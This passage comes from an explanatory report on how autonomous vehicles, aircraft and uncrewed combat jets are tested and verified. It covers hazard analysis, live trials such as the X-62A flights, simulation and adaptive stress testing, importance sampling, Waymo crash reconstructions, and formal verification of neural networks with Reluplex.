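Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. Suppose the vehicle is programmed to surface if it receives no messages from the operator for ten minutes. The support ship approaches to collect it, and the noise of the ship's engines drowns out the operator's messages. After ten minutes the vehicle surfaces under the ship, even though the engines, the messaging equipment and the software all worked as designed.

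This gives testers a specific situation to try, in which messages stop while a vessel passes overhead, and gives designers a reason to change the rule before anyone tests it with a real ship.

The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its safe limits was inadequate. The team also doubted the safety of the manoeuvre for returning control to the human.

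This is good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the department describes no comparison with a second team that used a different method, and fresh experts might have found some of the same issues anyway. It is also not known how many of the 50 would have led to an accident. The department warns that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' skill. STPA also does not produce probabilities, so it can show that the vehicle might surface under a ship but not how often to expect this.

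### Closed courses, simulated targets and exercises

The first fully live tests of a system usually take place on a closed course, where the test team controls everything the system encounters. For the underwater vehicle, this could be a bay without other traffic, with dummy mines in positions that only the testers know. If the vehicle misses a mine, the testers can check what it recorded near that position to find out why.

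When a situation is too dangerous or expensive to stage with real objects, testers can put a real vehicle in real surroundings and simulate the rest. This is called live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" refers to real people using real equipment, "virtual" to real people in simulators, and "constructive" to simulated people and equipment. For example, a vehicle in a bay might receive artificial sonar echoes from a simulated ship and have to avoid it. Its motors, battery and hull respond as they would in service, and a wrong decision does no harm. However, the echoes are only as realistic as the model that produces them.

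In an exercise, the system does its intended job with its operators and other forces, and testers evaluate the people as well as the system. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was built for. They must also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

What to test depends on the operator's role. If a person must approve each action, the Department of Defense advises testers to focus on whether the display gives that person enough information to decide. If the person only supervises, the tests should cover how well the system detects anomalies and raises the alarm, and how well the person responds. Involving a person does not guarantee human control. In missile defence, the department points out, the operator may have too little time to do more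 than blindly trust the system or refuse to trust it.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that engineers adapted in the 1990s to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI pilots in a programme called Air Combat Evolution. According to the Air Force's account in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team went from installing the first AI agents in the aircraft to flying them in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in less than a year. The team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

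The team increased the danger in steps. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres before it attacked in nose-to-nose encounters, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently of its software, but they never had to during the dogfights.

The X-62A was also convenient for comparing programs. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could switch autonomy algorithms on board in minutes, and that pilots sometimes completed tests for two research programmes within hours of each other. Breaking Defense reported that in the second programme, the live X-62A flew simulated fights against a virtual enemy beyond visual range.

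DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Breaking Defense that early flights had not revealed any "major problems" but had produced "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Realistic tests are meant to find such differences, and the programme found these by flying a real aircraft after testing in simulation.

Twenty-one flights are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all of them had been dogfights with the same software, a record without any interventions would only show, with 95% confidence, that safety pilots would have to intervene on fewer than about one flight in seven. In fact, the team changed an average of roughly 5,000 lines of the software per flight. The safety pilots also had very little time to take over, since an aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour covers 2,000 feet in just over a second.

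Kohler does not report who won the dogfights, and winning them was not the programme's purpose. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the team had to solve the problem of dogfighting so that it could start testing autonomous AI in the air. The trials are better evidence that a careful team can test an AI pilot safely than that the AI pilot was ready for use.

A later campaign, HAVE HEAT, tested more of the chain from sensing to action. According to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights while a live infrared sensor supplied targeting information to the AI agent.

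### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force plans to have 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 eventually, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. These uncrewed, semi-autonomous jets fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out broad orders from a human.

General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025. On a later flight of more than four hours, the aircraft used mission software from Collins Aerospace while a human operator sent it mission-level commands (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, citing a company statement). In October 2026, an F-22 fighter pilot directed Anduril's YFQ-44A from the air. The pilot gave general instructions, and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat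 tasks. The first flight of a third design, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, was reported the same month. *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) described the flight as fully autonomous.

The trials have also moved from test flights to exercises. In July 2026, an Air Force unit operated YFQ-44As for several days at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (*Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, Military Embedded Systems, 2026). Crews refuelled the aircraft, loaded them with inert missiles and launched them again. The aircraft also flew near crewed ones and took part in simulated scenarios, and the Air Force's operational test centre observed and collected data. Much of the exercise was about logistics, including how many people and how much equipment the aircraft need at a remote base. In September, *USAF's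 Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the aircraft would join a much bigger exercise, Emerald Flag, to test how they work with crewed forces.

By 1 December, a YFQ-42A had fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. The target existed only as data, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. A shot like this can test whether the missile leaves the bay safely and whether the aircraft can process a target and fire at it, but not whether the missile would hit a real aircraft trying to escape.

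On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off during a trial, injuring no one. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flying after safety reviews and software changes. The company's president said the fault came from a newly designed autopilot developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. If the company is right, the error was in basic flight control, not in the mission software's decisions. Conventional verification is meant to catch such errors, and an autonomous aircraft needs it as much as any other.

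Weiss and colleagues distinguished demonstrations, which show that a system can do something, from discovery experiments, in which testers stress a system to learn how it behaves. Most public reports about these aircraft describe demonstrations. They come from the Air Force or the manufacturers, and they do not state how many attempts failed, how often a human had to step in or how often the software chose a poor course of action. The reports show that the aircraft can fly, follow broad orders, operate from a working base and release a missile. The Air Force may have much better unpublished data.

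Testing has also overlapped with buying. Anduril and General Atomics received production contracts in June 2026, before the exercise in Nevada, the flight with the F-22 and the missile shot. Faults found in later trials may therefore require changes to aircraft already in production.

### What live trials miss and what the process has proved

DOT&E accepts that live operational testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". The guidebook describes the most accurate tests as expensive, slow and unable to cover many circumstances. A test range has only its own weather and terrain, and safety rules keep real aircraft and ships away from the most dangerous situations. The testers also choose the opponents, who may not think of the tricks a real enemy would use. A good result in a live trial is therefore strong evidence that the system works in the conditions of that trial, but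 much weaker evidence that it works in others.

DOT&E's approach is to use simulation for conditions that live tests can't reach, and to compare its predictions statistically with the results of physical tests. As in the underwater vehicle's test cycle, this comparison can't check the simulation in conditions that were never physically tested. Sixty passes over gravel can expose a simulator that leaves out the vehicle's rolling, but they don't show how well it models a type of seabed the team never visited.

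The Department of Defense admits that its end-to-end process is complex, needs a lot of expertise and produces large amounts of data to manage. It expects the savings from fewer late repairs and failures to "greatly offset these costs", but gives no figures and describes no comparison between programmes that did and did not follow the process. It refers readers to one 2016 conference presentation for more information about such processes. It does not claim that the methods in the guidebook guarantee success.

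Some evidence indirectly supports this process. The STPA case study found problems that the standard reviews had missed, and the X-62A flights revealed differences that simulation had not predicted. Neither tested the process as a whole, which would be difficult because few governments would pay two teams to develop the same vehicle in different ways. Each programme could more cheaply record its simulator's predictions before every live trial and publish them with the results afterwards. If the process works, the predictions should become more accurate with each cycle, even as the tests grow from a single sonar to a group of vehicles.

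## Simulation and automated search for failures

Most of the cheap tests in a staged programme are simulations. A computer can run millions of them without putting anyone at risk, but their value depends on which situations the testers choose and how closely the simulation matches the real world.

### From a domain to concrete scenes

An operational design domain such as "city streets by day, at up to 50 km/h" needs more detail before anyone can simulate it. Scenario-based testing breaks the domain into kinds of situation and describes each with a few parameters. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) contrasts this with judging a car only by its total mileage, since testers can concentrate on typical or dangerous situations. For the crossing with the parked van, the parameters might be as follows.

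| Parameter | Range | One concrete scene |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20 to 50 km/h | 42 km/h |
| Distance from the van to the crossing | 0 to 10 m | 2 m |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 0.5 to 3 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Distance of the car when the pedestrian steps out | 5 to 60 m | 18 m |
| Road surface | dry or wet | dry |

At 42 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly needs about 16 metres to stop, so this scene is a close call.

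At each short time step, the simulator calculates what the camera and radar would pick up, feeds this to the driving software and moves the simulated car according to the software's commands. The pedestrian moves too, and may hesitate if the car doesn't slow down. At the end, a scoring program records whether the car hit anyone, how close it came and how hard it braked. In runs without a collision, the closest distance separates a comfortable stop from a near miss.

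Combining ten values for each of five parameters gives 100,000 scenes, and with ten parameters the total is 10 billion, so testers have to sample. To find faults, they can draw values evenly from each range, which soon produces unusual combinations. To estimate how often the car will crash in service, they need a sample that matches real traffic, including correlations between parameters. For example, people probably step out in front of fast cars less often than in front of slow ones.

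Testers can also write scenes by hand or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies. Handwritten scenes include only situations that somebody thought of, while reconstructed scenes are realistic but limited to events that have already happened.

### Why recordings are not enough

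A much less resource-intensive test is to play a recorded drive through the software and compare its planned path with the human driver's. But because the recording doesn't respond to the software, small errors never build up. Suppose the software steers the car 2 centimetres too far left every tenth of a second. Each new frame of the replay puts the car back where the human had it, so the error never exceeds 2 centimetres, whereas in a closed loop the errors add up and the car is a metre off course after five seconds.

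In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to replay tests mainly because they cannot measure how well software recovers from its own mistakes. The tests may also reward shortcuts, such as predicting the path mostly from the car's current motion and using little information about the road. They also penalise safe paths that differ from the human driver's, which was only one of several good ones.

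The benchmark NAVSIM takes a compromise approach, simulating the car's planned movement against recorded traffic that doesn't react to it. This keeps the realism of recorded sensor data and runs on a large scale, but it can't show whether a pedestrian would have stepped back on seeing the car slow down. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, about 30% of participants complained of a lack of dynamic simulation.

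### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testing a system on random scenes is a slow way to find faults if it rarely fails. A search program can use the result of each run to choose the next one, but it needs to be selective, because a simulator can nearly always produce a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so testers learn little about the system by finding it. The paper's method therefore searches for the most likely way to reach a failure.

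Their method, adaptive stress testing, puts a program in control of the surroundings. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement, and the simulator moves forward one step. Mathematically this is a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and the latest choice, apart from chance. The program uses reinforcement learning to find the choices that earn the highest total reward. The reward has three parts:

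- at every step, log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in situation s
- at the end of a run with a failure, a large fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without a failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance, meaning how far the run was from a failure

The penalty guides the program towards a failure before it has found one, since missing by 2 metres scores better than missing by 20. Once it has found a failure, only the logarithms can improve the score. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path has the highest total. For example, a crash that requires one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9 before the bonus. A crash that requires two independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, scores −9.2, so the first crash ranks higher.

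Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was being developed to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The prototype came as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so they controlled the simulator's random number seeds and could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

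The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were already likely to lead to trouble, so these figures aren't failure rates. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found no near collisions with the same computing time.

In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. By the time the pilot obeyed, his aircraft was below the other one and climbed towards it. In another, three aircraft received instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this weakness, which came from coordinating aircraft in pairs, and were working on it.

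The researchers also ran two simulators in parallel to look for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, in the reverse search, 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Testers could use a comparison like this after a software update to find what has become worse.

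The method depends on the probabilities in the simulator. Lee and colleagues assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. They also judged that some of the failures, in which an aircraft suddenly swerved vertically towards another, were even rarer than their model predicted, because the model left out the early warnings that pilots receive.

Failures may still exist when a search finds none. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that searches based on reinforcement learning tend to return to failures they have already found and cover the rest poorly. Testers have since used adaptive stress testing on driving systems, flight management systems and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), which also cautions that stress testing gives no guarantees.

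### Estimating how often failures happen

The failure rate is the combined probability of all paths to a crash, not just the most likely one. For ACAS X, separate studies estimated this rate by sampling. Lee and colleagues report that, over about 6 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was about 17 in 100,000 with ACAS X and 22 in 100,000 with TCAS.

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a crash per encounter is to simulate encounters as often as they occur naturally and divide the number of crashes by the number of runs. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of crashes, so a typical error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If the car crashes once in a million encounters, 100 crashes take about 100 million runs.

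Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous encounters more common and then correcting for it. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure. Testers start with p, the natural distribution of encounters, and construct q, a harsher distribution. They draw n encounters x₁ to xₙ from q, run the car in each, and calculate:

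estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed in encounter i and 0 if it did not. The ratio p/q is a weight, so a crash in an encounter that the testers made 10,000 times more common counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a well-chosen q makes crashes happen once in 100 encounters, and each crash has a weight of about 0.0001. About 10,000 runs then produce the 100 crashes needed for a 10% error, and multiplying the crash rate in those runs by the weight gives an estimated real crash rate of one in a million.

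A badly chosen q can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose half the car's natural crashes involve other cars cutting in and half involve pedestrians hidden behind vans, each at a rate of 0.5 per million encounters. The testers think only of cutting in. Their q raises the rate of those crashes to 1 in 100 but happens to lower the rate of crashes with hidden pedestrians to 1 in 10 million. In 10,000 runs, they will almost certainly see about 100 crashes from cutting in and none with pedestrians. They will report 0.5 crashes per million encounters, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is twice as high.

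About one such test in 1,000 would include a crash with a hidden pedestrian. That crash would have a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 500 per million. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but nearly every individual test would give half that rate. If q left out hidden pedestrians altogether, even the average would be wrong.

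*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test that mixes natural and dangerous manoeuvres to limit the effect of errors in its approximate model of which manoeuvres are critical. This precaution helps with moderate errors but would not be enough in the example, because if a tenth of the 10,000 encounters were natural, the chance that those 1,000 included a crash with a hidden pedestrian would be only about 1 in 2,000.

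Another problem is the number of choices in each encounter. An encounter's weight is the product of the ratios for every choice the testers altered, and 300 ratios of 1.05 multiply to more than 2 million. A few encounters with enormous weights can then dominate the estimate. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a remedy, which is to alter only the choices at critical moments.

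### A real car in virtual traffic

By 2020, researchers had used importance sampling to speed up simulated tests of lane changes. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites a speedup of 2,000 to 20,000 times. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues extended the approach to longer drives in traffic.

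Researchers trained virtual vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. In most recorded driving nothing dangerous happens, so a neural network trained on all of it learns very slowly. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and kept the critical ones, such as another driver running a red light. The network learned to choose manoeuvres that minimised the variance of the crash-rate estimate, rather than ones that caused as many crashes as possible.

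In two simulation tests, the method was about 2,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The team then tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan, surrounding it with virtual vehicles. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the saving as a factor of 1,000 in its headline, but as 99.99% of the miles, or a factor of 10,000, in its text. Both figures fall within the researchers' range of 1,000 to 100,000.

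The 10,000-fold speed-up is relative to slow testing in the same model of traffic, so dividing Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by 10,000 does not show that 27,500 miles are enough. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the fast test gives the same wrong answer as the slow one, only sooner. The weights also come from that model, so anyone who relies on the estimate needs separate evidence that the model is right.

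A traffic model built from ordinary driving data may produce critical events at the wrong rate, because the data contain so few of them. To compensate, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes matches real crash statistics. The method assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors, which holds only for small changes, so it repeats the adjustment in small steps.

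### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, took its simulation scenes from real crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It kept 72, leaving out crashes without usable records or maps, those on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and those in which neither of the first two parties was a suitable passenger vehicle. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them without knowing who the customer was or what the reconstructions were for.

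The researchers replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software replaced the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, in 52 simulations and the responder in 39.

If the human driver had been speeding and the software kept to the limit, the software would reach the junction later and miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore shifted the software's starting point so that the two would still collide if neither took evasive action. The other road user never reacted, which generally made the test harder. The researchers ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

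| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Same crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe crashes, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48% to 37% in one of these, but from 11% to 0.7% in another.

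As initiator, the software avoided every crash by stopping at red lights, yielding and staying in its lane. This shows that it did not repeat the human drivers' mistakes, but not that it makes no mistakes of its own. The collection includes only scenes in which a human driver had a fatal crash, so it leaves out scenes that humans handle easily but the software might not, such as an unusual reflection on a wet road. A car could avoid all 72 crashes and still be more dangerous than a human driver. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, caution against treating the result as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

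Comparing the software with people who had just been in fatal crashes also favours the software. A later Waymo study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, tested a model of a reference human driver on the responder crashes, except those in which another vehicle struck from behind. The model starts each conflict with the same earlier behaviour as Waymo's software, so the study compares only emergency responses. It leaves out the benefit of driving that prevents emergencies, which accounted for 20 of the 32 crashes the software avoided as responder.

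### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers traditionally built simulated streets and sensor models by hand, but newer simulators learn from recordings. Neural rendering reconstructs a street from camera footage and shows it from viewpoints the camera never had. Other programs generate new images or make simulated ones look more realistic. World models predict how a whole scene will change in response to the car's actions.

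These methods reduce manual work and can make scenes look much more realistic. But Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the resulting sensor data are still synthetic, even if the program learned them from real measurements. Guan and colleagues warn that the predictions of world models can be badly calibrated in rare situations, which is a serious weakness for testing. A model trained on millions of ordinary pedestrians may have had very few examples of children running out from behind vans, and it may generate a convincing image of a child who accelerates too slowly.

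Guan and colleagues recommend measuring a world model's predictions separately in rare scenes. An average over all scenes would hide poor predictions in the few that matter most. They also recommend comparing the plans the model rates highest with what happens when the car carries them out in a closed loop.

### How well simulated results carry over

A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates false confidence by hiding failures that will occur on the road, while one that is more difficult produces false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that exist only in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulated failures only partly carried over to physical vehicles, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance software. In the survey reported by *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*,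 practitioners said in about half of the follow-up responses that simulation may fail to capture real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated where the differences between simulation and reality come from. They drove a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks with obstacles, and built a matching simulator. They ran hundreds of tests in four set-ups, using both a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands and a system with separate modules for perception, planning and control.

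| Set-up | What the car senses | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated images | Simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated images | Real car |
| Mixed reality | Real images with virtual obstacles added | Real car |
| Real test | Real images | Real car |

Pure simulation underestimated how much real driving varies. Using a real car made the movement more realistic but did not solve the sensing problem. Of the three substitutes for real tests, mixed reality came closest and was the only one to reproduce the real failures. Differences in sensing affected the car's behaviour more than differences in movement did, so a better camera model would have helped more for this car than a perfect tyre model.

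The result may not hold for full-size cars. The depth sensor had a range of only 5 metres, and the obstacles stood still. A car at 100 km/h on a wet road depends much more on its tyres and brakes, and oncoming headlights create sensing problems that an indoor track doesn't have.

Evidence from the wider literature is patchy. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 26% (61 studies) used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A study that uses only one group can show, for example, that simulated images resemble real ones, but not whether the remaining differences would change the outcome of a test from a crash to a safe stop.

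### Judging a simulator's credibility

A simulator with accurate tyres and brakes but poor radar reflections can support a claim about braking distances, but not one about detecting a child beside a van. Developers therefore have to state the claim first and then compare the simulator with physical tests that bear on it, using runs that played no part in tuning the simulator. (A UN rule on automated driving requires evidence that virtual tests are credible.)

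The comparison should cover the verdicts as well as the images or speeds. Suppose a team stages 200 versions of the van scene on a track, with a dummy pedestrian, and simulates the same 200. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | Collision on the track | No collision on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in simulation | 12 | 10 |
| No collision in simulation | 8 | 170 |

The verdicts agree in 182 cases, or 91%, but a simulator that never produced a collision would agree in 90%. More importantly, the simulator missed 8 of the 20 real collisions. With so few collisions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

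A common shortcut is to physically re-create only the scenes that failed in simulation. This exposes failures that occur only in the simulator, but it misses scenes that pass in simulation and would fail in reality. Checking both failed and passed scenes is more important when a search program chooses them, because the program looks for anything that produces a failure. If the simulated radar has a fault at one particular angle, the search may find that fault before it finds one in the car.

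The team also has to state the conditions under which the comparison holds. Even if all 200 track tests took place on a dry road at 20 to 50 km/h, the simulator will still produce results for 70 km/h or fog that look just as precise as the others. The software should at least flag any run outside the tested range.

Errors that the simulator shares with the system are the hardest to find. Suppose a developer trains both the car's prediction software and the simulated pedestrians on the same recordings, and nobody in the recordings turns back halfway across the road. The car then never expects a pedestrian to turn back, and the simulation never includes one who does. The car passes millions of tests despite this error, and running more only makes the result look more certain.

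Building the simulator from different data, with a different team, reduces this risk. Running the same scenes in a second simulator is another inexpensive check, because if the results disagree, at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may rely on the same published model of how pedestrians walk. If that model leaves out people who turn back while crossing, someone has to observe real crossings to discover the omission.

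## Mathematical proof and monitoring during operation

Tests in a simulator or on a track cover only the inputs the testers tried, so a car that stops for pedestrians who step out 18 and 19 metres ahead might still fail to stop for one at 18.5 metres. A mathematical proof can cover all of the infinitely many distances between 18 and 19 metres.

Proofs about ordinary software are well established. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites computer-checked proofs for a C compiler and the core of an operating system. Those proof methods work on explicit rules, but a neural network has only learned weights, so it needs different methods.

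### Bounding a neural network

Engineers first state a set of inputs and the outputs that would be unacceptable for any of them. A verification program then calculates the range of values each layer of the neural network can produce from those inputs. If the final layer's range contains no unacceptable output, then no input in the set can produce one.

Suppose a tiny network turns a car's offset from the centre of its lane into a warning level. The offset x can be anything from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right), and engineers want to prove that the warning level y never exceeds 1.5. The network calculates:

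a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Both a and b are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each can range from 0 to 1, so the program calculates that y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which would put the car on both sides of the lane.

The program can fix this by splitting the problem at x = 0. To the right of centre, b is zero and a is at most 1. To the left, a is zero and b is at most 1. The warning level therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the property for every offset in the range.

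Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each ReLU can be either active or zero, so 300 of them allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Their program, also called Reluplex, put off splitting for as long as possible. It temporarily allowed a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, tried to repair the mismatch, and split only after five repairs to the same ReLU. It also tightened the bounds as it went. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the others.

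### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu is a version of ACAS X, which other researchers had tested by searching for failures. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft equipment. Developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

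An earlier assessment used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulated encounters could rule out bad advice in one that wasn't simulated. The table gives seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove.

| Property | Networks with a proof | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (a low score is good) | 41 of 45 | 4 ran out of time |
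| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 of 36 | 35 had counterexamples |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 of 42 for each version | none |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 of 1 | none |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 of 1 | 1 ran out of time |
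| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 of 1 | 1 had a counterexample |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the engineers had wrongly left this out of the property. The program could not detect this mistake. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, which simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

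The successful proofs cover only the networks' advice. They do not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with work on that question. They also acknowledged that their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so it could not strictly guarantee its results.

### What the tools can attempt now

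Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

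The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems, with an average time limit of about two minutes per question. Each has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. The organisers thought its 18 questions were worth attempting, but that doesn't show how many the tools could answer. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a question may cover only a small set of inputs. A typical question is whether a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of one particular image. A proof that it does covers only that image and its close neighbours, so a different photograph needs a new proof.

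A verification tool is itself a program that may have faults. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers often don't know the right answer in advance. They rely on disagreements between tools, and they require a counterexample from any tool that reports a property is false. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after sampling the network and searching for its extreme outputs. Such answers, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound", may be good evidence but are not proofs.

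Rounding errors remain a problem nine years after Reluplex. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small numerical tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another refute it, and both count as correct. Under the 2026 rule, which the organisers accept is a compromise, such a counterexample still earns points but can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

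### Steering between clear weather and fog

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues applied these methods to end-to-end steering, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. They trained four networks to steer a simulated car at 20 miles per hour, two on a highway and two on an urban main road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear weather and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

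The researchers had to describe fog as a set of inputs. Allowing every pixel to vary independently would include images that no camera could produce. Instead, they rendered each view twice from the same position, once in clear weather and once in fog, and blended the two:

image(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1.

The verification program then had to consider only one unknown number per view. It divided the range of s into 16 pieces, bounded the steering for each piece and took the worst result. The researchers did the same for night and low sun.

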